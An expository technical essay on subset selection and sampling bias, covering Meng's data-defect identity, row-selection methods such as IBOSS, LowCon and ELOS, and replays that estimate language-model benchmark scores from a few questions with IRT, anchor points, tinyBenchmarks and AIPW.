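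The proof writes the covariance of R and y over the pool in two ways. It equals f times the difference between the two averages. It also equals ρ times the product of the standard deviations of R and y, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the identity. The identity assumes no model, but using it to correct an estimate would require knowing ρ, which depends on the unobserved marks.

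Under simple random selection, ρ is zero on average and typically about 1/√N in size. It shrinks as the pool grows, which is why a poll of 1,000 people is almost as accurate for a large country as for a small one. When people choose for themselves whether to answer, nothing makes ρ shrink. Setting the squared error equal to the variance of a random sample gives the number of random answers that the self-selected ones are worth:

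effective size ≈ f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Meng applied this formula to surveys before the 2016 US presidential election. He took 2.3 million self-reported voting intentions, about 1 percent of eligible voters, and estimated that ρ was about −0.005 for support for Donald Trump. By the formula, these answers are equivalent to 0.01/(0.99 × 0.000025), or about 404, random answers. Pesce and Riccomagno cite the same case, rounding the figure to 400, as a reason not to analyse a large dataset just because it is available.

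If half of all voters support a candidate, a correlation of only 0.005 means that 0.95 percent of the supporters answer and 1.05 percent of the others do. The candidate's share in the sample is then 47.5 percent instead of 50. With 2.3 million answers, the usual margin of error would be less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the analyst would be very confident in a wrong figure.

The identity also applies to questions an evaluator picks on purpose. If an evaluator has 1,000 questions spread evenly over the difficulty range of the running example and runs only the 50 easiest and the 50 hardest, the bend makes the average too low by about 0.086. This corresponds to a ρ of −0.06, about twice the typical size for a random draw. Fewer than 30 random questions would typically give an equally accurate average. Balancing on x and x² removes the part of the correlation caused by the bend. The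 rest comes from variables the evaluator did not balance, and only random selection keeps that part small.

### From the pool to the world

Random selection protects the estimate only if every selected item is scored. Suppose half the tasks in a pool are short and half are long, and an agent passes 80 percent of the short ones and 40 percent of the long ones. If 30 percent of the long runs crash and the evaluator drops them, the expected pass rate rises from 0.60 to about 0.64. The crashes make ρ positive even though the draw was random. Rao and Valliant both stress that surveys with missing answers need some kind of model, whichever school the statistician belongs to. Counting each crash as a failure avoids the problem, if the evaluator means the score to treat crashes that way.

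Random selection also offers less when the sample is small. The textbook interval for a proportion performs very poorly when the true rate is near 0 or 1. If an AI model misbehaves on 2 percent of a large pool of prompts, a random sample of 50 contains no failures more than a third of the time, and the textbook interval is then zero plus or minus zero. The estimator is still unbiased, but an evaluator who trusted that interval would conclude that the model never misbehaves on these prompts.

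Random selection also does not correct for leaked questions or overrepresented topics in the pool itself. If the target is every request that users might make, f in Meng's identity is the benchmark's share of those requests. For 1,000 benchmark questions and a million possible requests, f is 0.001. If the correlation between a request being in the benchmark and the model passing it were just 0.01, the full benchmark's score would be off by about 0.16, taking S as 0.5. Running more of the benchmark cannot reduce this error. An evaluator with access to a month's user requests could instead draw 400 at random, and the standard error of the estimated pass rate for that month would be at most 0.025.

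## Simulations: subset selection with planted model errors

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the formula that generates the outcomes, deliberately fits a different one, and can measure the resulting error in the fit from each subset. Statisticians have used such simulations to compare selection rules with uniform random selection.

Random selection is easiest to beat on variance error. Li and Meng generated 1,000 points around the line y = x + 1, drew ten at random, and fitted a line to them that was far from the true one. That was a single draw, picked as an illustration, but it shows the kind of error that the other methods try to reduce.

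### Three rules that need no outcomes

The extreme-value rule of Wang and colleagues is called IBOSS (information-based optimal subdata selection). It processes the variables one at a time and removes the rows it has selected before moving to the next variable, so the order of the variables can matter a great deal. In a small two-variable example, Pesce and Riccomagno got very different subsets depending on which variable came first.

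Meng and colleagues introduced LowCon in 2020 to limit the worst-case bias of the fitted coefficients. Li and Meng recount that when the linear model is wrong, it is easy to construct a subset for which this bias is arbitrarily large. LowCon looks for a subset with a low condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the information matrix. A ratio near 1 means that the data determine every combination of coefficients about equally well. The version that Kong and colleagues tested generates 100 Latin hypercube designs, which are patterns of k points with exactly one point in each of k slices of every variable's range. It keeps the design with the lowest condition number and selects the data row nearest to each point. The design leaves out the outermost 1 percent of values at both ends of every variable, so LowCon tends to avoid the rows that IBOSS selects.

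Kong and colleagues' own method, published in October 2026, is called ELOS, for expected loss optimal selection. It minimises

Ψ = Σ xᵢ′(Xₛ′Xₛ)⁻¹xᵢ

where the sum runs over every row of the pool and Xₛ contains the selected rows. Ψ is the variance of the predictions, added up over the pool, in units of σ². It equals the VAR in Wiens's minimax criterion divided by k and has no term for bias, because ELOS relies on the average guarantee described earlier.

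Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a large pool, so the program starts from the IBOSS subset and improves it by swapping rows. With d coefficients, it runs d rounds of swaps. Each round replaces the k/d selected rows that contribute least with the k/d unselected rows that would contribute most. On a pool of 4.2 million rows, this took about four seconds.

### A planted error that acts like noise

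Kong and colleagues' main simulation uses pools of 100,000 or 1,000,000 rows with 15 variables, and subsets of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 rows. The outcomes follow a linear formula plus noise with σ = 1 and a planted error of

τ sin(x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₅²)

with τ set to 0, 1, 3 or 5. To score a subset, they fit the linear model to it, predict the whole pool, and calculate the percentage by which the squared error exceeds that of the same model fitted to the full pool. The table shows this excess error, averaged over 100 runs, for some of the simulated pools and for two sets of real records.

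| Pool and subset | Random | IBOSS | LowCon | ELOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed variables, τ = 0 (100 of 1,000,000) | 22.0% | 1.7% | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Heavy-tailed variables, τ = 5 (100 of 1,000,000) | 22.6% | 1.6% | 10.8% | 1.3% |
| Normal variables, τ = 5 (100 of 1,000,000) | 18.9% | 11.4% | 18.0% | 6.4% |
| Chemical sensor readings (1,000 of 4,188,261) | 1.6% | 5.2% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| Songs (1,000 of 515,345) | 12.0% | 1.2% | 13.6% | 0.8% |

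The first two rows are almost the same, although the planted error in the second has about 12 times the variance of the noise. The planted error is too irregular for this to show robustness. The sum of squares inside the sine typically varies by more than 100 between data rows, while the sine repeats every 6.3, so data rows with similar values get unrelated errors. In a straight-line fit, these errors act like extra noise. With pure noise, fitting 16 coefficients to 100 random data rows would give an excess of about 16/83, or 19 percent, at every τ. With normal variables, random selection's excess was 19 to 20 percent at every τ.

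The simulation shows how much the extreme rows reduce variance. The reduction is largest when the variables have heavy tails, because a few rows then lie very far out and make the slope estimates more precise.

The last two rows of the table use real predictors and simulated outcomes. Kong and colleagues fitted a linear model to all the records, resampled its residuals at random, and added them to the model's predictions. They acknowledge that this procedure may understate structured errors. The linear model is correct by construction, so a wrong model can't explain why IBOSS did three times worse than random selection on the sensor data. A more likely reason is that the variables are readings from one array of sensors and tend to move together, so taking the extremes of each one separately can leave some combination of them poorly measured. ELOS considers all the variables jointly and avoided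 the problem.

LowCon beat random selection in the simulations but lost to it on both sets of records, where there was no model error to guard against. IBOSS was ten times better than random selection on the songs and three times worse on the sensors. Because results vary this much, the choice of test data can determine which method does best, and in these studies the people who chose the data had usually invented one of the methods.

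### How large the error must be

In an appendix, Kong and colleagues tested three other planted errors with τ = 3. One is a curve that rises with distance from the centre, one depends on the product of two variables, and one is a step that adds 3 to the outcome whenever the first variable exceeds 1. ELOS handled the first two well. With the step, its excess error when selecting 1,000 rows was 27 percent from a pool of 100,000 and 39 percent from a pool of 1,000,000.

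The appendix compares ELOS only with a method that uses the outcomes to choose rows, and that method's excess was about 8 percent. It doesn't report random selection, but by a rough calculation from the stated distributions, a random subset of 1,000 rows would have an excess of about 3 percent, around a tenth of ELOS's. ELOS does worse because of bias. It selects rows far from the threshold on both sides, and the fitted line spreads the jump over that whole distance, so its slope is too shallow for most of the pool. A larger pool made this worse because its extreme rows are even farther out.

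The errors that ELOS handled well could hardly have biased the slopes. The sine, the distance curve and the product term all keep the same value when every variable changes sign. Such terms do not bias the slopes in Box and Draper's sign-reversed designs, and a subset with rows from both tails of a symmetric pool is close to such a design. The distance curve is also close to its upper limit on nearly every row, so the intercept absorbs it. All four errors are bounded, whereas an omitted quadratic term keeps growing towards the extremes, where IBOSS and ELOS take their rows.

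ELOS falls behind random selection at a smaller step when more rows are selected. By the same rough calculation, the threshold is about twice the noise standard deviation with 100 rows and about half of it with 1,000.

The earlier formulas cover a smooth bend in one variable. A random subset of a uniform pool behaves approximately like Box and Draper's narrower design, so the two-ended design predicts the pool worse than a random subset once the bend β₂ exceeds about 1.2σ/√k. With σ = 0.5, that threshold is 0.06 for 100 questions and 0.02 for 1,000, both below the running example's bend of 0.15. For estimating only the average mark, random selection becomes better at an even smaller bend. In the running example it is already better with four questions, although the mix of difficulties adds some scatter.

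Extreme points are therefore a good choice when data are scarce, noise is high and the linear model is nearly right.

### Rules that use the outcomes

Another family of methods draws rows at random with unequal probabilities and weights each sampled row by the inverse of its probability. Most of this work concerns logistic regression, which models the log odds of a yes-or-no outcome as a linear function, and Poisson regression, which models the log of an average count the same way.

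The standard version has two stages. The first uses a random sample to estimate rough coefficients. The second gives each row in the pool a sampling probability proportional to the gap between its actual and predicted outcomes, multiplied by a measure of its influence on the coefficients. This requires the outcome of every row, so it saves computing time rather than measurements. Someone who wants to avoid running an AI model on most of a benchmark can't use it.

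Mahendran, Thompson and McGree (2022), in *A model robust sub-sampling approach for Generalised Linear Models in Big data*, replace the single assumed model with a list of candidates and average the sampling probabilities calculated under each. Their simulations use pools of 10,000 rows with two variables. After a first sample of 100 rows, they draw between 100 and 1,400 more. The four candidate models include the square of the first variable, of the second, of both or of neither. One candidate generates the data, and they choose rows using the probabilities from that candidate, from a wrong one or from the average.

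Choosing rows under a wrong model noticeably raised the coefficient error, while choosing them under the average did almost as well as using the right model. Random selection was generally the worst. However, the final fit always used the right formula, so the experiment measures only the effect of selecting rows under a wrong model, not of fitting one.

On real data, model-guided selection sometimes did worse than random selection. One dataset contains the red, green and blue values of 245,057 pixels from photographs of faces, of which 50,859 show skin. Each of eight candidate models was judged against its own fit to the full data. Selecting rows under one model at a time gave a higher error than random selection once the second sample exceeded about 1,300 rows. Selecting them with probabilities averaged across the models gave the lowest error throughout. Mahendran and colleagues suspect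 that one of the eight models described the data very poorly and inflated the total error. On taxi records from New York, random selection had the highest error.

Their later method deals with a wrong formula in the fit itself. Mahendran, Thompson and McGree (2025), in *A subsampling approach for large data sets when the Generalised Linear Model*, proceed as follows:

1. Draw a pilot sample at random and fit the working model to it.
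2. Fit a more flexible model with extra terms to the same pilot. The difference between the two fits is an estimate of the misspecification.
3. For every row in the pool, estimate how adding it would change the prediction error, counting both variance and squared bias.
4. Draw the second sample with higher probabilities for rows that reduce this error more. Raising the probabilities to the fifth power sharpens the preference.
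5. Fit the working model to both samples together, with inverse-probability weights.

Only the pilot needs outcomes before the second draw, so in principle the method also works when outcomes are expensive. It also uses weights, so it goes beyond selection alone.

The simulations test the method on pools of 10,000 rows with two variables between −1 and 1, using a pilot sample of 300 and second samples of 700 or more. The planted errors are squares and products of the variables, scaled to a standard deviation of about 1. In the linear case, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, as in the running example, but a planted squared term produces a bend more than 20 times as large as the one in that example. The part of the outcome that the working model is meant to capture has a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.6. A simple plot of the pilot sample would show a misfit of that size.

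With these errors in place, the standard outcome-based probabilities did worse than random selection in both logistic and Poisson regression. The new method generally did best, and it lost little when there was no planted error. This ranking is less convincing than it looks because Mahendran and colleagues score the methods by the same loss that the new method is designed to reduce, and they compute it on the selected rows instead of the whole pool. The standard probabilities are higher for rows with large gaps between outcome and prediction, which are often the rows where the working model fits worst. A subset full of such rows will score badly even if its weighted fit predicts the pool well. This may be why, on the pixel data, the standard methods' loss grew as the subset got larger.

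### An unrecorded variable that does not confound

Apart from the step, all of these planted errors are smooth functions of recorded variables. Pesce and Riccomagno are the only ones here to add an unrecorded variable. They simulate 105 points from

y = −5/3 − x/2 + 0.35 sin(x²) + z/9 + ε

and select 12 of them. When the rule considers only x, IBOSS and the sequential method of Drovandi and colleagues (2017) choose the same points except for one. When it considers z as well, IBOSS pushes its points farther towards the edge. Pesce and Riccomagno plot these choices but report no estimation errors.

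They also drew x and z independently, so z is not a confounder in the sense used here. If the selection rule ignores z, z only adds a little noise, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If they had made z equal to x plus independent noise, z would have shifted the fitted slope by 1/9 on average under random selection and under every rule that chooses rows by x. A simulation with true confounding would therefore confirm what the theory already proves. It would be more informative to simulate imperfect proxies, such as a noisy record of which questions have leaked, and measure how much bias remains after balancing on them.

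### One million mortgages

Pesce and Riccomagno's largest example is about finding rare outcomes. They use the sequential method on a simulated dataset from Drovandi and colleagues with 1,000,000 mortgages, of which 1,031 ended in default. The recorded variables are credit score, age of the house, years in the current job and credit card debt. The method works as follows:

1. Lay a grid over the recorded variables, in this case with 2,205 points.
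2. Take a starting sample of 5,000 records and fit a logistic regression.
3. Find the grid point where one more observation would be most useful, given the current coefficients.
4. Add the unused record closest to that point, refit the model, and return to step 3 until there are 6,200 records.

They then train several models and test them on 10,010 further cases, 10 of which are defaults.

| Model and training data | Defaults found (of 10) | False alarms (of 10,000) |
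|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, selected records | 7 | 235 |
| Random forest, random records | 0 | 0 |
| Random forest, selected records | 8 | 282 |
| Neural network, random records | 0 | 0 |
| Neural network, selected records | 10 | 824 |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The forest trained on random records labelled every case as safe and was right 99.9 percent of the time, while the forest trained on selected records was right 97.2 percent of the time. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a lender cares about the ten defaults. A random sample of 6,200 records contains only about six defaults, too few for a forest to learn much from.

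The forest clearly learned something from the selected records. It caught eight of the ten defaults in the test by flagging 290 cases, while flagging 290 at random would catch 0.3 on average. But the comparison with random records is unfair, because a forest trained on them may rank borrowers well even if it flags nobody. Lowering that forest's cutoff until it also flagged 290 cases would show whether the selected data improved the ranking, but Pesce and Riccomagno don't report this. They also don't try the simpler alternative of keeping all the known defaults and drawing the other records at random. And with only ten defaults in the test, catching eight is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent.

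### The base rate a model learns

The selected subset can contain more defaults than a random one because records were chosen by their recorded variables or because they were chosen by outcome. Choosing by recorded variables, for example by taking more borrowers with heavy debts, leaves the chance of default for a given kind of borrower unchanged, while choosing by outcome changes it. One of the starting samples that Pesce and Riccomagno tried included all 1,031 defaults, but they do not report which starting sample produced the test results or how many defaults the 6,200 records contain.

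The results suggest a distortion. Only 7 of the 242 cases (3 percent) that the logistic regression flagged were defaults. If its probabilities had been right and the cutoff had been one half, at least half of the flagged cases should have been defaults. So either the cutoff was much lower or the model had learned a default rate that was far too high.

Suppose a lender keeps each default with probability s₁ and each of the other records with probability s₀. Let p(x) be the true chance of default for a borrower with characteristics x. Among the records kept, the odds of default at x are

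[p(x) / (1 − p(x))] × (s₁/s₀)

Taking logarithms turns the factor into an added term, log(s₁/s₀), that is the same for every borrower. Logistic regression models the log odds as an intercept plus a slope for each variable, so if that model is right, the added term shifts only the intercept. Subtracting log(s₁/s₀) from the fitted intercept therefore corrects the model.

For example, a lender could keep all 1,031 defaults and draw 5,169 of the 998,969 other records at random, again giving a sample of 6,200. Defaults are then 17 percent of the sample instead of 0.1 percent, s₁/s₀ is 193, and the correction is 5.26. An uncorrected default probability of 50 percent becomes 0.5 percent after correction, and 90 percent becomes 4.4 percent.

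If the predictors are fairly weak, the variance of the slopes from this sample is only about 20 percent higher than with all million records. With a random sample of the same size, 6,200 records, it would be about 160 times as high as with all of them. This sample is 0.6 percent of the data but contains most of the information about which borrowers are riskier. It contains no information about the overall default rate, which has to come from the known totals.

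The correction does not change the model's ranking of borrowers. With corrected probabilities and a cutoff of one half, the lender would flag almost nobody. Using the uncorrected probabilities with that cutoff amounts to treating a missed default as 193 times as costly as a false alarm. That may be a sensible policy, but the lender should choose it deliberately.

The same arithmetic applies when an evaluator deliberately fills a set of safety prompts with known failures, and correcting the failure rate then requires more than selection.

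A random forest has no intercept, but one can divide its predicted odds by s₁/s₀ if its probabilities are accurate for the enriched sample. Correcting the intercept is less reliable when the logistic model is wrong, because the best-fitting slopes then depend on the mix of borrowers in the sample. An enriched sample gives risky borrowers more influence, and changing the intercept can't restore the slopes that the full data would give. The correction also fails when the selection probabilities depend on both the outcome and the recorded variables, as in the two-stage methods, because the shift then differs between borrowers.

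Inverse-probability weights handle both cases, because the weighted fit still approaches the fit to the whole pool. Mahendran and colleagues (2022) use them with a first sample for logistic regression that draws, on average, half its rows from each outcome. With that sampling on the mortgage data, each ordinary record would count 969 times as much as a default. Such uneven weights lose part of the precision gained by including so many defaults.

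## Replays of complete records: capability scores from a few questions

A simulation is only as realistic as the error the experimenter builds into it. Benchmark researchers can work with real errors instead, because public leaderboards have recorded many AI models' marks on every question. In a replay, the researcher treats some of these models as new and hides most of their marks. The other models keep all their marks and serve as reference models, from which a method can learn how the questions relate to each other. The method chooses which questions to reveal marks for and estimates each new model's score on the whole benchmark. The researcher then compares the estimates with the true scores.

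The target in a replay is the score on the whole pool, so leaked questions and overrepresented topics don't count as errors. The working model can still be wrong. In the running example, it was a line relating marks to difficulty. Here it is usually a formula, fitted to the reference models, that relates marks on a few questions to the score on all of them. The formula is misspecified for a new AI model whose passes and failures follow a different pattern from theirs.

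### Item response theory as optimal design

Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. Its two-parameter version gives the chance p that an AI model with ability θ passes a question with difficulty b and discrimination a:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty, and increasing a makes it rise more steeply around that point. The researcher estimates a and b for every question from the reference models' marks. With those values fixed, a new model's marks on a few questions are enough to estimate its θ.

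Fisher information measures how precisely a mark determines θ. If u is the mark, 0 or 1, the logarithm of its probability changes with θ at the rate a(u − p). Fisher information is the average square of that rate:

I(θ) = a²p(1 − p)

The information from separate questions adds up, and the variance of the estimated ability is roughly one divided by the total. Because ability is the only unknown, the information matrix is a single number, and this total is also its determinant. Running the most informative questions maximizes that determinant, so it is D-optimal design for the IRT model and requires the same trust in the model.

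In IRT, the best questions depend on θ, the ability the test is meant to estimate, whereas the best points for fitting a straight line don't depend on its coefficients. A short test that suits average models can therefore measure a strong one poorly. Take two questions of difficulty 0, one with a = 1 and one with a = 2. For a model of ability 0, the question with a = 2 gives four times as much information (1 against 0.25). For a model of ability 2, it gives less (0.07 against 0.10), because the model almost always answers it correctly.

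Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) deal with this in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* by choosing questions one at a time. After each answer, they re-estimate θ and run the remaining question that gives the most information at that value. The chosen questions tend to have a difficulty close to the model's ability, so a weak model and a strong one would both pass about half of theirs, and a plain average of the marks would be almost useless for measuring either model's ability. The method therefore involves more than selecting questions, because it needs the IRT formula to turn marks into an ability estimate.

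The formula is also least reliable for questions that every reference model failed, which are the ones that would separate the strongest new models. Raising such a question's estimated difficulty, b, always improves the fit to the data, so only the prior assumptions keep b finite.

### Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, describe all these methods as two decisions: which questions to run, and how to turn the marks into an estimate. In the anchor points method (Vivek and colleagues, 2023), the evaluator clusters questions on which the reference models got similar marks, then runs only the most central question of each cluster. The estimate is the mean of the marks on those questions, weighted by cluster size, so apart from these fixed weights the method consists only of selecting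 questions.

The weights are based on the assumption that a new model will do equally well on all questions in a cluster. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* tested this on HellaSwag, a benchmark of commonsense reasoning. Questions lay an average of 10.09 units from the centre of their cluster when measured by the reference models' marks, and 12.48 units when measured by new models' marks. Some increase is inevitable, since the clusters were built to fit the reference models. The paper's method starts by running ten common questions, finds the reference models that answer most like the new one, and uses only those models to choose more questions. With 20 to 40 questions, this cut the error by 31 percent on average compared with the best of the older methods, but the new models were selected at random from the same leaderboards as the reference models.

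Clusters built from the reference models' records can give a stronger model the wrong score. Suppose every reference model failed the same 200 of 1,000 questions. Those questions have identical records, so a single question with a weight of 0.2 can represent all of them. If a stronger model passes half of the 200, they should add 0.1 to its score, but the single question adds either 0.2 or nothing. A random subset of 50 questions would contain about ten of the 200.

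The tinyBenchmarks method (Maia Polo and colleagues, 2024) uses IRT for the second decision. It estimates the new model's ability from the subset, predicts its chance of passing each question that was not run, and averages predictions and observed marks over the pool. A refined version, GP-IRT, mixes this estimate with a cluster-weighted mean. As Bowyer and colleagues give it, the weight on the cluster mean is

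λ = b̂² / (b̂² + σ̂²/4n)

where b̂ is the estimated bias of the IRT prediction, σ̂² the variance of the marks and n the number of questions. This is Box and Draper's balance of bias against variance, applied to the estimate instead of the design. With σ̂ = 0.5, 50 questions and a bias of 0.02, the cluster mean gets a weight of 0.24. With a bias of 0.08 it would get 0.84. But b̂ comes from setting aside some reference models and predicting their scores, so it is too small if the formula fits new models worse than it fits those.

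Hofmann and colleagues compared their adaptive method with both. They fitted the IRT model to 102 language models and tested it on checkpoints (versions saved during training) of six others. To check validity, they ranked the checkpoints by estimated ability and by accuracy on a different benchmark for the same skill. With ten questions, a checkpoint's two ranks differed by an average of 10.1 places with the adaptive method and 20.0 with anchor points. With 100 questions, the averages were 8.7 for the adaptive method and 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks. The adaptive method also gave much smoother training curves. However, early checkpoints do little better than guessing, so the test mostly covered models weaker than the 102.

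### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) ran the broadest replay in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, testing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks of 277 to 50,000 questions each. They report marks from at least 84 models on each benchmark, though their appendix lists 83 models for six benchmarks. Each method had access to a new model's marks on 50 questions.

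They divided the models in two ways. In one set of replays, a random three quarters of the models served as reference models and the rest as new ones, so the new models resembled the old. In the other, the weaker half served as reference models and the top 30 percent as new ones. This second split is closer to how developers use benchmarks, since they usually test a model hoping it is better than the last. Zhang and colleagues repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in percentage points for eight of the methods.

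| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Similar models, 200 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain mean | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Random subset, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 1.5 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
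| Anchor points, regression | 3.6 | 13.4 | 4.1 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, IRT only | 3.5 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, GP-IRT | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

When the new models resemble the reference models, the choice of questions hardly matters, and most of the improvement comes from the second decision, the estimate. A regression on a random subset has an error of 2.9, compared with 4.8 for the plain mean, and searching 10,000 subsets for the best one reduces the error by only another 0.2.

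On stronger models, the same regression has an error of 13.6 points, about three times that of the plain mean. Using four times as many questions cuts the plain mean's error by more than half but reduces the regression's by less than a fifth, to 11.1 points. Most of that remaining error is bias error by the definitions used here. Two other methods had larger errors than the regression with 50 questions. Lasso, a regression that selects which questions to use, had an error of 16.6 points, and a method that fills in the missing marks from a few common factors had an error of 14.9.

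Weighted anchor points, the nearest case to selection alone, get slightly worse, from 4.9 to 5.6. However, they were no better than a random subset to begin with, and with 200 questions they are more than a point worse on both similar and stronger models. Choosing questions by the reference models' marks and then averaging gained nothing overall, and it gave up the protection against bias that a random draw provides. None of the 11 methods used stratified random selection with strata defined by the reference models' marks.

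Zhang and colleagues also write that the plain mean beats every other method when it gets twice as many questions, even on similar models. Their averages don't fully support this. The plain mean errs by 3.3 points with 100 questions, while three of the regression methods err by 3.0 or less with 50. When the plain mean gets 200 questions and these methods get 100, their errors are about equal.

### Why the regressions fail

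A simplified regression that uses only the subset's average mark shows part of the problem. Suppose the reference models' true scores average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.07. With 50 questions and σ = 0.5, sampling noise also has a standard deviation of 0.07. The best linear prediction then moves only halfway from 0.50 to the observed average, because half of the variance in observed averages is noise. This is sensible for a model that resembles the others, but a new model with a true score of 0.80 gets a prediction of 0.65 on average.

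With 200 questions the prediction would move 80 percent of the way, and the error would drop from 0.15 to 0.06. The replays show a much smaller improvement, so there must be another cause. One likely cause is the questions that every reference model failed. Because all the marks on such a question are identical, the regression can't estimate how it relates to the full score. It therefore gives the question no weight, and passing it doesn't raise a stronger model's predicted score. Adding questions doesn't change this. The full regression also has to estimate 200 coefficients, on some benchmarks from only about 40 reference models.

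Models can differ in which questions they pass as well as in strength, and both differences matter. Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models pass and fail the same questions, beyond the agreement expected by chance from their scores. Two models that each pass 80 percent of questions would agree on 68 percent by chance. If they agree on 84 percent, which is halfway between 68 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain mean, the error was larger for new models with a low similarity to the reference models.

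Bowyer and colleagues repeated the test on stronger models with seven benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used 30 reference models and a tenth of each benchmark's questions. Their own method picks questions whose marks are closely related to the full score but not to each other, then fits a regression that also uses pairs of questions. They also tested it on a family of models, such as Meta's or Google's, with no member among the reference models (on six of the seven benchmarks). The average errors, again in percentage points, were as follows:

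| Method | Similar models | New family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' subset and regression | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| tinyBenchmarks, GP-IRT | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Anchor points, weighted mean | 3.8 | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| Random subset, plain mean | 2.8 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

It made little difference to most methods whether the new models came from a new developer. But when the new models were stronger than the reference models, the method that had been best became the worst. Its error was still 7.6 points when the reference models covered the bottom 70 percent instead of the bottom half, reaching up to the weakest of the new models.

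Weighted anchor points got worse by 0.7 points in one replay and by 5.2 in the other. The number of reference models may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues had up to 224 weaker models to cluster with, and with only 30, many more questions have identical records. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't assume the drop will be as small as 0.7 points.

### A correction that tolerates a wrong predictor

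Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is the only method in Zhang and colleagues' comparison that beat the plain mean on average for both similar and stronger models. It is a case of the correction by random sample described at the start. With n questions drawn at random from a pool of N, the estimate is

(average mark on the n questions) + ((N − n)/N) × (average prediction on the other questions − average prediction on the n questions)

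Suppose the pool has 1,000 questions and a new model passes 32 of the 50 that the evaluator ran, a score of 0.64. The predictions average 0.50 on those 50 questions and 0.54 on the other 950, which suggests the sample was slightly harder than the rest. The estimate is 0.64 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.678.

The predictor in this example is inaccurate. It predicted that the model would pass half of the 50 questions, and the model passed nearly two thirds. But only the difference between the two average predictions enters the formula, so an error that is the same on every question cancels. Even predictions unrelated to the marks add little error, because under random selection their averages on the two sets of questions differ only by chance. That difference shrinks as the sample grows, so the estimate approaches the true score even with a wrong predictor.

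Zhang and colleagues' predictor is also a regression and uses the same reference models, but it still works when the new model is stronger than they are because its data points are questions rather than models. It fits the new model's marks on 50 questions to the reference models' marks on the same questions, then uses that fit to predict the new model's marks on the rest of the pool. The evaluator drew the 50 questions at random from the pool, but has no way to make last year's models a random sample of next year's.

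AIPW gains less precision from a worse predictor. It can reduce the variance of the plain mean by at most a fraction r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between predictions and marks. With 50 of 1,000 questions and r = 0.5, that limit is 24 percent, which corresponds to a 13 percent reduction in the typical error. Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of 12.6 percent on stronger models, against 30.4 percent on similar ones. With 200 questions, the reduction on stronger models was only 2.3 percent. A poor enough predictor can even make the estimate less precise than the plain mean. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which proposed a closely related method, gives a deforestation example in which a crude predictor raised the number of labelled cases needed from 35 to 40.

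### Active testing

AIPW draws questions with equal probability and uses predictions afterwards. Active testing, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses predictions to decide which questions to draw. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. They measure a loss, which is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and estimate its average over the pool:

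1. Use a second language model, the surrogate, to predict the loss on each question.
2. Draw a question with probability proportional to its predicted loss.
3. Run it, and repeat step 2 with the remaining questions until the budget is spent.
4. Average the losses with weights that correct for the unequal probabilities.

If m is the position in the sequence of draws, M the budget and q the probability of the question drawn, its weight is

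v = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

When questions are drawn with equal probability, every weight is 1. On the first of 50 draws from 1,000 questions, a question that is four times as likely to be drawn as under equal probabilities gets a weight of 0.29, and one that is a fifth as likely gets 4.8. As with inverse-probability weights in surveys, the estimate is unbiased however poor the surrogate is, and a good surrogate lowers its variance.

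Earlier versions retrained the surrogate after every answer. Berrada and colleagues instead used a language model as the surrogate, showed it a few solved examples once, and left it unchanged. Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 questions, this reduced the error by 32 percent on average compared with random selection. The surrogate could be weaker than the model under test. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing the 70-billion version, and Llama 2 models also worked for testing the newer Gemma 3.

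The method did badly in one case, on film reviews with many incorrect labels. When the surrogate and the tested model are both confident and the label is wrong, the surrogate predicts a small loss but the actual loss is very large. Such a question is rarely drawn, but when it is, it gets a large weight, which can spoil the estimate. Berrada and colleagues also show how to estimate the error from a single run. Their nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true error 88 percent of the time.

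*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) still requires the estimate to be unbiased for the whole pool. Both methods rely on weights as well as selection.

### Newer predictors and stronger models

Most replays from 2026 still hold out models at random. *SparseEval* (2026) collected marks from 5,000 models, far more than Zhang and colleagues had, and tested its method on a random 100 of them. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) had only 18 models, all of which process audio, and used 12 at a time as reference models. With 30 questions or fewer, anchor points did best, while regression and IRT did worse, probably because 12 models are too few to fit them. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) extends adaptive IRT to marks between 0 and 1 and tests it on five sets of four held-out models. These experiments show which method works for another model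 of the same kind, but they don't address the failure that Zhang and colleagues found.

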